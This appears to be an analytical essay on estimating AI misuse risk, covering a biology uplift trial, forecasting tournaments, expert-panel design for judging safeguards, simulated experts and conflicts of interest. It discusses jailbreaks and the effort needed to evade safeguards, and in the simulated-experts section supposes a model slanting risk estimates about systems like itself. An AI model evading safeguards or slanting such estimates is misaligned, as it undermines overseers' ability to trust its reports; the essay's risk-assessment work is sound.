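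In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues similarly found no clear difference in accuracy or calibration between people with and without the title of doctor or professor, between people from universities and from government, or between age groups. They did find some evidence that the 54 participants who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

These results are about choosing among people who work in a field. Testing whether outsiders can be more accurate than they are requires asking both groups the same questions.

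### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups, which spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

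The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using language models. They had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles.

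Five people in the internet group managed it (6.6%), and four in the AI group (5.2%). But the AI group made more progress along the way, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Before the results of the wet lab trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their forecasts with the outcome. The trial's designers had also made assumptions when they decided how many people to recruit.

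| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues also ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists, though about three virologists would be expected by chance.

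The ranking is less certain than it looks from the medians. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences when they compared the superforecasters with all the specialists, or the virologists with everyone else. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about 6.5% of the time if the groups didn't differ. To check whether the result depended on a few individuals, they also redrew the sample at random many times, and the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the redraws. The order is therefore probably right, but the evidence comes from one survey about one trial.

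### What the virologists got wrong

The virologists were wrong mainly about beginners. A model of uplift uses the difference between success rates with and without AI, which is 10 percentage points using the virologists' medians and 8 using the superforecasters'. (Differences between medians may not match what a typical individual expected.) The virologists' medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.33, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' figure is closer to the multiple of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimate with a statistical model that pools evidence from all the tasks, though their range of 0.69 to 2.35 includes both figures.

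The virologists' median estimate of the risk without AI, however, was more than four times too high. An analyst who relied on it would have thought that unaided beginners were much more dangerous than they are.

Small errors about single steps may explain part of this. If a task has three independent stages with equal chances of success, a 30% chance of finishing corresponds to 67% at each stage, since $0.67^3\approx0.30$, and a 6.6% chance corresponds to about 40%, since $0.40^3\approx0.064$. A virologist who thinks beginners get through each stage 67% of the time, when they really do so 40% of the time, will overestimate their chance of finishing by a factor of more than four. The trial's stages weren't independent or equally hard, but errors compound in the same way in any long sequence. Virologists may also overestimate how well beginners do alone because the beginners they see have someone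 to ask for help.

People who train beginners ought to forecast more accurately than virologists in general, but Parry and colleagues don't separate the two groups. The experience of the trial's designers isn't encouraging, though. They consulted experts and ran pilot tests, and the full sequence still proved much harder than they expected. They also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed without one.

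These misjudgements weakened the trial. Its designers had sized the sample to detect the large effect they expected from AI. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Every group expected too much from AI

All three groups of forecasters expected AI to clearly raise the completion rate, but it didn't. Four people succeeded in the trial's AI group and five in the other group, which is too few to rule out a doubling. Even allowing for chance, though, the forecasts for the AI group were too high. A standard 95% interval for four successes among 77 people runs from roughly 1% to 13%, and the superforecasters had predicted 16%.

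Hong and colleagues note that forecasters in social science also tend to overestimate the effects of whatever an experiment is testing. A panel could use this as a base rate (the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases) and lower its estimate of uplift before it looks at any biology.

It would be risky to lower the estimate far, because the trial measured the models of mid-2025. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors points out that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the ones they had. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. The author also thinks the trial settled much of the argument about what beginners can do without AI, and that it surprised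 most specialists and superforecasters.

Later work makes the AI half of the result look more dated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A 2026 model gave correct advice on DNA assembly that the earlier ones had got wrong. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on lab inexperience to stop attackers. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and together with their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience, so specialists are still debating what beginners can do, even after the trial.

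Three months after the first survey, 65 of the original respondents learned the results and answered again. They now expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts will hold up, since progress on AI tests has been faster than most forecasters expected. The 2026 figure may well be too low, because bad advice was one of the things that held participants back.

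The same people barely changed their minds about the danger to the public. Before seeing the results, they put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage at 0.3%, and afterward they put it at 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The people who predicted the trial best had started with a similar view of the outbreak risk, with a median forecast of 0.18%. Correctly predicting how beginners do in a laboratory apparently doesn't settle what to think about attempts, secrecy or how diseases spread.

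### Four months of argument about catastrophe

Specialists and generalist forecasters can disagree much more on questions that nobody can check soon. From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast threats from pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Participants answered alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then tried to persuade one another in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, treats these forecasts as the gold standard for future biological catastrophes but acknowledges that the groups disagreed.

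Superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed more about engineered pathogens than about natural ones. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and biorisk experts gave 0.85%. For an engineered pathogen, the figures were 0.8% and 3%. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction, and the experts gave 1%.

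The organisers kept these questions out of the group discussions because they feared that participants would come up with dangerous ideas. On the questions that were discussed, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will soon embarrass them.

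The hundredfold gap is weak evidence of what the biosecurity field as a whole believes. The tournament had only 14 biorisk experts, of whom eight were graduate students and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers also recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose members may worry about it more than most.

The experts' own answers were also hard to reconcile. They considered an engineered catastrophe more likely than the superforecasters did, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks by 2050 that kill more than 100,000 people was zero. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and about 0.04 by other groups. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their specific ones, or that the experts were considering routes to disaster that the questions didn't cover.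 An analyst who asks for a separate estimate of each step can at least spot such inconsistencies and ask about them.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy as specialists answering within their own domain. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

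That is decent evidence that a good forecaster can stand in for a specialist on short-run questions with public data. It is weaker evidence that forecasters could manage without specialists, because each group of superforecasters eventually worked with a group of specialists and could draw on their knowledge.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology and underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists in both areas, which made them more accurate about carbon removal and less accurate about AI. They predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while specialists predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from specialists. One of these outcomes was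 a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, far more than choosing one group over the other would have.

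The Institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so these results don't show whose long-run fears are right.

### A panel that estimated the effect of safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer to the subject of AI safeguards. In it, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various AI capabilities and protective measures would change that risk.

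The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an association of researchers in engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 24% in biosecurity only, and 17% in wet-lab biology only. The forecasters had done well in geopolitical tournaments.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the Institute published the forecasts.

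Being wrong about when AI will gain a capability doesn't spoil an estimate of the risk if it does, which is a good reason to ask for conditional estimates. But people may not stand by such an estimate once the condition comes true. In the first survey about the Active Site trial, when AI had already passed the virology threshold, the median respondent put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.3%, far below the earlier conditional estimate of 1.5%. The panels were different, and respondents may have decided by then that the test meant less than it seemed to. Still, an analyst would be wise to ask again after the condition has come true.

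The experts then considered a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. They put the annual risk there at 1.25%. (The Active Site respondents gave a similar 1.3% when asked to imagine that half of the novices had completed the core tasks.) With protective measures in place, the figure fell to 0.4%. Taking the medians at face value, the measures remove

$$\frac{1.25-0.4}{1.25-0.3}=\frac{0.85}{0.95}\approx 0.89$$

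or about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

This figure covers a package of measures, so it isn't the share $s$ that an analyst of safeguards needs. The scenario combined a requirement that companies keep the weights of frontier models private, measures against jailbreaking, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. If the AI measures stop 80% of the added risk and screening stops 45% of the remainder, the total is 89%. The total is the same if the AI measures stop 45% and screening stops 80% of the remainder. A company deciding whether to improve its classifiers needs to know how much the anti-jailbreaking measures achieve, and it couldn't work that out from even a perfect estimate for the package.

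The Institute sorts its experts by expertise in biosecurity and wet-lab biology. Its description of the panel lists no expertise in AI safeguards, though some of those who had attended AI workshops may have had it. Biologists can estimate how much the danger falls if non-experts lose the help of AI. Red teamers are better placed to judge whether measures against jailbreaking would deprive non-experts of that help, because a doctorate in biology or a strong record of forecasting geopolitics does little to answer that question.

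### Where base rates help and where forecasters lack the facts

Forecasters are most useful when specialists tend to ignore a relevant record of past outcomes. For example, to estimate a novice's chance of completing a long procedure, specialists can judge the individual steps, and forecasters can then ask how often people finish anything of that length and difficulty without help. For the tasks in the Active Site trial, both should now start from the measured rate of 6.6%.

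There is good historical data on the damage done by natural hazards. Forecasters can count many past epidemics, for example, although they still argued about which centuries to include. The difference in available data probably helps explain why the tournament's two groups nearly agreed about natural pathogens and were furthest apart on extinction from an engineered one.

Attempts are harder to estimate because someone has to decide what counts as one. Most of the tournament's forecasters counted only confirmed uses of biological weapons that had caused enough deaths to qualify, so most of the questions had a base rate of zero. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where a group would have used such a weapon if it had been able to get one. A misuse model should include failed attempts because its next parameter is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Forecasters can turn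 a terrorism researcher's list of plots into a sensible rate with a range, and can do the same for persistence.

Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which makes their estimates of success with an AI model less reliable when the question involves future models. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by describing a particular model and its test results, and asking only what a novice could do with it. Forecasters may then help to temper overestimates of uplift, either by giving their own estimates or by running the discussion, as they did in a study by the research organisation SaferAI.

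Forecasters have the fewest base rates to draw on when they estimate how well the safeguard itself works. A forecaster who has never seen a jailbreak can still learn that UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and conclude that the next system will almost certainly have some too. Forecasters could also make a reasonable estimate of how soon after release someone will publish a universal jailbreak, because there are public precedents and the answer comes quickly. But to estimate whether a novice would need three hours or three hundred to evade the safeguard, they would need test logs, ban records and details of planned fixes, and the company that built the safeguard has most of that information.

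## Covering a causal chain that no single expert knows

Hardly anyone has worked in every field that a model of AI misuse draws on, so analysts usually conclude that a panel needs members who together cover all of those fields. They are right, but some of their reasoning is weaker than it looks, and this affects how to organise the panel.

### Does anyone know the whole chain?

The argument holds only if no career provides every kind of experience and people can't learn what they're missing by reading a briefing or talking to colleagues.

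Superforecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial better than virologists did, which suggests that people without direct experience can sometimes estimate a step in the causal chain well.

The claim about careers holds better in biology than in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues regard cybersecurity and AI as closely related, and expect fewer people to know both biology and AI. Such people are scarce now, but Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread. That would close only one of the gaps, because a virologist who uses AI every day will learn how it can help a beginner in the lab, but not how many people want to start an epidemic.

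Recruitment figures show that experts' time is hard to get, but they are much weaker evidence that few people have the knowledge. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its December 2025 study of cyber misuse, and nine accepted. For its earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, it invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The December study asked for weeks or months of work in people's spare hours, and a busy expert may decline for that reason alone.

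Nor does anyone need to hold the whole chain in mind. The probability of completing a sequence of steps $s_1, s_2, s_3$ is

$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3)=P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\,P(s_3\mid s_1,s_2).$$

This is exact, so three people who each know one step can reach the right answer together. The second has to estimate her step for the attackers who completed the first, and the third for those who completed both. Splitting the work makes each estimate easier, but it also requires making sure that each expert knows which attackers remain after the previous step.

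### One panel for every parameter

An analyst can avoid most hand-overs between experts by asking the same people about the whole causal chain. SaferAI did this for the ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which required roughly 50 estimates from each expert. To reduce the work, SaferAI skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

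Murray and colleagues keep one group of experts because making one estimate helps with the next. Using one group also makes it possible to keep each person's figures together when combining the answers. SaferAI's simulation does this by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges.

Keeping each expert's estimates together can change the result considerably. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success each, and another expects one attempt with a 0.1% chance. The first implies five successes a year and the second 0.001, for an average of 2.5. If the figures had come from separate panels, the analyst would have no reason to pair the two high figures, and the average over all four combinations would be about 1.3. The two high figures belong together if the first expert has noticed that easy attacks attract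 more attackers, but if that expert is simply a pessimist, pairing them preserves the pessimism in the average.

The drawback is that everyone has to answer questions they know little about. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities barely changed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. Another reason may be that cybersecurity experts see more of how attacks work than of how many people attempt them.

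Experts could protect the result by giving wide ranges on questions outside their expertise, but not all of them did. SaferAI measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group average, and found that it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This is not a test of accuracy, because the group average may itself be wrong. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI figure the organisers had supplied. Another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of AI capability.

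A small check by Murray and colleagues is more reassuring. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. He objected to all three false ones. A reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight, so the check doesn't prove that he would notice nearly all of them. The check also covered only his own field, and a virologist, for example, might miss a false figure about how persistent terrorists are.

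The nine experts did not have to estimate how well safeguards work, because the study assumed that attackers had full access to the AI. It left out the probability that an attacker gets such access, on the grounds that even leading models could still be jailbroken, and proposes adding it later. Estimating that probability would take red-teaming expertise, so either the panel would have to grow or its members would have to answer one more unfamiliar question.

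### A separate panel for each issue

Nuclear engineers divided up an even longer causal chain. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants. In such an accident, the reactor core overheats and melts, and may break through the steel vessel that holds it. Pressure or burning hydrogen may then break the containment building and let radioactive material escape.

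Critics had attacked the use of expert judgement in a 1975 federal study, and reviewers had found fault with the first draft of NUREG-1150. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the organisers designed a formal process in response. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, by Harper, Breeding and colleagues, lists 31 issues that went to five panels. Another group dealt with how often accidents would occur.

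| Panel | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-vessel | 6 | How much hydrogen forms inside the reactor vessel |
| Containment loads | 7 | The load on the containment at the Zion plant when the vessel breaks |
| Structural response | 8 | The pressure at which Zion's containment fails |
| Molten core and concrete | 2 | Whether the molten core melts through an inner containment wall at Peach Bottom |
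| Source term | 8 | How much radioactive material escapes from the vessel |

The organisers asked reactor makers, electricity companies, engineering firms, national laboratories and government agencies to nominate members. They looked for people who had published on the issues, worked on them directly, or managed or advised on research about them. They also wanted a variety of employers and viewpoints. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists diversity of opinion among the method's principles. The selection rules barred anyone with a stake in the study's findings.

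The in-vessel panel shows how the organisers applied these rules. Of its nine members, three worked for national laboratories, two for consulting firms, and one each for the reactor maker Westinghouse, the Electric Power Research Institute, a university, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself. Evidently the organisers did not count working for a reactor maker, or for the agency that had commissioned the study, as a stake in its findings. Harper and colleagues concede that they could not satisfy every criterion for every expert on every issue.

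Members could propose changes to the list of issues. They spent half a day learning to express their beliefs as probabilities, and a practice quiz showed most of them that they were overconfident. They then usually had about three months to prepare their own analyses before giving their estimates, which all received equal weight. A specialist with a handful of questions could think far more about each one than SaferAI's experts could about each of their 50.

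Even so, some estimates depended on very few people. The structural-response volume of *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, by Breeding, Harper and colleagues, reports distributions from three experts for the pressure at which the Zion plant's containment would fail, and from four for the Surry plant's. Dividing the chain into panels gives each question to people who know the subject, but there may be few of them.

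The panels could work separately because both used pressure as a common measure. The loads panel could estimate how much pressure an accident would produce, and the structural panel could estimate how much the building would withstand, without either knowing the other's subject. Defining "failure" took more care. The structural results for Surry distinguish between leaks, ruptures and catastrophic ruptures, and the project staff had to convert some experts' answers before combining them.

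The lists also overlapped in one place, since the structural panel and the panel on molten core and concrete were both assigned failure of the pedestal under the reactor at the Grand Gulf plant. The structural experts know how much damage the pedestal can take, and the other panel knows how molten material attacks concrete. But unless each panel knows which part of the question it should answer, both may answer all of it.

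AI misuse has few units as convenient as pressure. Time is probably the closest. Red teamers can measure how many hours a safeguard adds to an attack, and terrorism researchers can estimate how many people would spend that much extra time. The terms "attempt" and "success" are much easier to misunderstand.

### Specialists joined by people who know two neighbouring steps

A less demanding arrangement has each specialist estimate only the parameters they know and adds people who understand two neighbouring steps. Each pair of neighbouring steps needs at least one such person, but nobody has to know the whole chain.

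A biologist who has run uplift trials, for example, knows what beginners do in the laboratory and what they ask an AI, so she can check that the laboratory estimate and the AI estimate describe the same beginner. A fraud specialist who watches banned users come back knows how account checks work and has some idea of how long people keep trying. These experts read both questions and the reasons behind both answers to find out whether the second group's estimate starts from the situation where the first group's ended, and neither has to supply the numbers for both.

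SaferAI's pilot combined estimates from two groups in this way, but made no one responsible for the link between their estimates. Professional forecasters put the chance that a crime group develops working malware without AI at 25%, and cybersecurity experts then estimated how that figure would change with AI. Even in this short exercise, some experts interpreted the question differently, and SaferAI dropped the answers of two who later confirmed that they had misunderstood it.

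One link in the larger cyber study still needs an expert who knows both sides. One of the study's models follows criminals who steal login details and sell them to other criminals. It covers their work in detail until the logins go on sale, but much of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses them in a ransomware attack. SaferAI estimated this later stage only roughly, and suggests linking the model to one of its ransomware models in future. Someone who investigates ransomware attacks and has traced some of them back to purchased logins would know both.

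That person would notice that the two models don't fit together as they stand. The ransomware model begins with an attacker breaking in through a flaw in internet-facing software, but an attacker who has bought a login doesn't need to do that. An analyst who multiplied the two models together would be assuming that the attacker has to break into the same company twice.

### What goes wrong at the joins

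Two panels can use "success" for different events. Biologists might estimate the chance that a novice makes and releases a virus, while epidemiologists estimate the deaths from an engineered epidemic, and both may call their event a successful attack. Righetti put the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%, so multiplying the two panels' figures without including that chance would overstate expected deaths about fivefold.

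Mismatched units cause the same trouble. SaferAI distinguishes a campaign, in which a criminal may send thousands of phishing emails, from an attack, which has one target. A threat analyst may count ten campaigns a year while a penetration tester estimates a 0.1% chance of success against one target. Multiplying the two numbers gives one success a century. If each campaign reaches 1,000 targets, the right answer is ten successes a year.

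A dropped condition is harder to spot, because every expert involved can be right. In this invented example, 100 novices want to make a dangerous virus with an AI's help, and anyone the safeguard stops gives up.

| Group | People | Chance of getting past the safeguard | Chance of then succeeding in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| More able | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| Less able | 90 | 10% | 1% |

Red teamers correctly estimate that 17 of the 100 will get past the safeguard. Biologists correctly estimate that 2.9% of the 100 would succeed in the laboratory if they all had the AI's help. Multiplying these figures gives $100\times0.17\times0.029\approx0.49$ successes. The true number is

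$$10\times0.8\times0.2+90\times0.1\times0.01=1.69,$$

more than three times as many. The 17 who get through include eight of the ten more able people, and about 10% of the 17 succeed. The biologists needed a question about those 17, but got one about all 100.

The mistake makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. Successful attacks fall by 42%, from 2.9 to 1.69, but the reduction looks like 83% because the safeguard stops 83% of the people.

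An expert and an analyst can also both count the same obstacle. A biologist who estimates how well a novice would do with an unprotected assistant may picture the one she uses herself, which refuses dangerous requests. Her estimate is then too low because it already includes some of the safeguard's effect, and the analyst applies that effect again. If a novice has a 0.5% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with an unprotected model, a safeguard that removes 80% of the difference leaves a residual uplift of 0.3 percentage points per attempt. If the biologist says 1% instead of 2%, the calculated uplift is 0.1 points, a third of the true figure.

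SaferAI took precautions against both kinds of error. In the pilot, it told participants to assume that the attacker could use the AI's capabilities and had already completed the earlier steps. In the larger study, it left out steps whose failure another step already covered. It sometimes set the attacker's chance of evading defences to 100% when other estimates already included the chance of detection. An analyst with several panels should have one team write all the questions, because that makes such rules easiest to apply.

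Each question can then begin with a short description of the hand-over. The biologists' version might describe a person whose questions to the AI have all been answered in full, who has spent three months on the project and who intends to continue. The biologists would count producing a working virus as success, and would ignore arrest and loss of interest because other experts are estimating those.

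Stating conditions in the question also helps with connections between steps that are far apart. For example, a more capable AI may both attract more attackers and make each of them more likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs of parameters and one with ten has 45, and that most current models treat the parameters as independent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture the connection between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Nobody can recruit an expert for each of 45 pairs, but an analyst can give every panel the same description of the AI and the attacker, so they at least all imagine the same situation.

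### A coverage matrix

Before sending questions, an analyst can check a proposed panel with a table that has a row for each parameter and a column for each person. In the invented example below, a filled circle means the person works directly with evidence about the parameter, and an open circle means they know enough to question someone else's estimate. The rows roughly follow the order of a biological attack.

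| Quantity | Terrorism researcher (university) | Fraud specialist (bank) | Red teamer (paid by the developer) | Safeguard engineer (developer) | Biologist and AI evaluator (nonprofit) | Biologist (university) | Epidemiologist (health agency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | ● | | | | | | |
| Persistence | ● | ○ | | | | | |
| Bans and identity checks | | ● | | ● | | | |
| Patching speed | | | ○ | ● | | | |
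| Evasion cost | | | ● | ● | ○ | | |
| Success with an unprotected model | | | ○ | | ● | ○ | |
| Success without AI | | | | | ● | ● | |
| Damage | | | | | | ○ | ● |

Five of the eight rows have only one filled circle, although a list of these seven people would look varied, with six employers or funders among them. One terrorism researcher supplies both the number of attempts and the persistence of the people who make them, so a single misunderstanding could distort two estimates. The evasion cost row has two filled circles, but the developer pays both people.

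Averaging the members' answers would hide these differences in expertise. If all seven gave a figure for attempts, the report could present the average as the estimate of seven experts, but the terrorism researcher, the only member who studies the subject, would have just a seventh of the weight. Discussion may bring the others closer to the researcher's view, but that would make the seven answers even less independent.

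An analyst can also read down the columns to see who understands two neighbouring steps. Only the fraud specialist has marks for both persistence and the safeguard. Without that person, nobody on the panel could say whether the delay the red teamer measured is the kind that makes people give up.

The gaps show whom to invite next. A second terrorism researcher would be more useful than a third biologist, because the researcher would strengthen two rows and the biologist's row already has two experts. A tester from a government body such as UK AISI could provide an estimate of evasion effort from outside the company. The engineer may have to remain the only source on patching speed, in which case the analyst should say so beside the estimate.

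Every important row needs at least two people, if only because people drop out. In SaferAI's pilot, two of the 11 who had accepted couldn't attend, and two more left halfway through. Many invitees also decline, so filling ten places at the larger study's acceptance rate would mean inviting about 48 people.

The circles are judgements, and experts may claim more of them than they deserve. An analyst could test them by adapting Murray and colleagues' check. Each expert would review a page of estimates from several rows, including a few false ones, and the analyst would note which false ones the expert missed. Someone who objects to a false figure for laboratory success but accepts one for persistence probably shouldn't have a circle in the persistence row. The analyst would have to tell everyone afterwards which figures were false, so that nobody uses them in the real estimates.

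### Simulated experts as a stopgap

When nobody suitable will fill a row, an analyst may be tempted to ask an AI. SaferAI did this to estimate the effect of AI for eight of its study's nine risk models, and used human experts for only one. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

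On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and in some cases the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

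So the simulated experts agreed with people mainly where people already agreed with one another. They differed most from the human panel on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the panel was most divided and another informed opinion would have been most useful. The comparison also can't show who was right, since nobody knows the true values. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' estimates leaned towards well-documented subjects and differed from one model to another. This suggests the models' estimates may be less reliable on questions about would-be bioterrorists, about whom little has been written.

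The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than those of the human experts. SaferAI suggests this could reflect real agreement, or that the simulated experts were too similar. A second round of estimates did not improve their answers, though it usually improves people's. In some cases they gave lower estimates of uplift for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

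Newer models may do better on all of these points. But a language model that estimates the danger of language models is judging systems like itself, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this circularity could become more serious as models become more capable. A model that recognises what its answers are for might slant them, and human reviewers would have few measured outcomes to check them against. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to be more sceptical of such estimates than of human ones, even when the two are equally accurate.

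Simulated experts are still useful for testing a questionnaire. If five of them interpret "attempt" in three different ways, real experts may do so too, and finding this out in advance takes almost no effort. Simulated experts can also provide a provisional figure for a parameter that hardly affects the result. In the coverage matrix, however, all five belong in one column, under the name of the company that made the model. If that company also built the safeguard, they don't make the estimate more independent.

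## What counts as a conflict of interest when judging a safeguard

Listing each panel member's employer, as the coverage matrix does, reveals only the most obvious conflicts of interest. The university biologist in the example might own shares in the developer. The developer pays the red teamer, but might also offer a bonus for each flaw found, which would give the red teamer a reason to make the safeguard look weak. An analyst has to decide which of these ties matter and whether each would raise or lower the estimate.

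### A circumstance, not an accusation

Medicine has long dealt with conflicts of interest, because many doctors and researchers have financial relationships with the companies whose products they prescribe or study. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 Institute of Medicine report, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions concerning a primary interest. This definition, which draws on Thompson (1993), is widely used.

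The primary interest is the purpose of the professional work, which for a member of a safeguard panel is to produce an accurate estimate. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and the wish to help friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest. According to the report, rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. An engineer's friendships at the company might affect her estimate more than her shares do, even though the friendships cannot be quantified.

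A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect. An employee who owns shares in the company has a conflict even if their estimate is accurate. Saying so describes their situation and doesn't imply that they are dishonest. If someone does distort a judgement to protect an investment, the committee regards that as a different offence, such as scientific misconduct.

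People with a conflict often ask others to judge their work rather than their finances. The committee replies that most of those affected can't judge the work, and that those who can may find the problem only after it has caused harm. This reply is even stronger for AI safeguards, because later experience with a drug may expose a biased trial, but nobody expects to learn how many attempts a safeguard would actually have faced.

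The committee also rejects the common distinction between actual and "perceived" conflicts, since outsiders can't see a person's motives in either case. To avoid treating every suspicion as a conflict, it would count only circumstances that a policy specifies in advance, based on past experience.

### Bias, motivated reasoning, disagreement and blind spots

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and it can arise without any conflict of interest. The virologists who overestimated what beginners would achieve in the Active Site trial may have done so because they were used to beginners who had a supervisor.

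A conflict of interest can lead to bias through motivated reasoning, in which a person who wants to reach a certain conclusion looks for evidence and weighs it unevenly, usually without noticing. Suppose a safeguard engineer reads two red-team logs. The first records a jailbreak that took 6 hours, so she checks whether the tester had unusual skills or inside information. The second records one that took 60 hours, and she accepts it. Her questions about the first log are reasonable, but the same questions might have revealed problems with the second. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people it affects don't know that their behaviour has changed. So when an expert sincerely says that owning shares doesn't affect their judgment, that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

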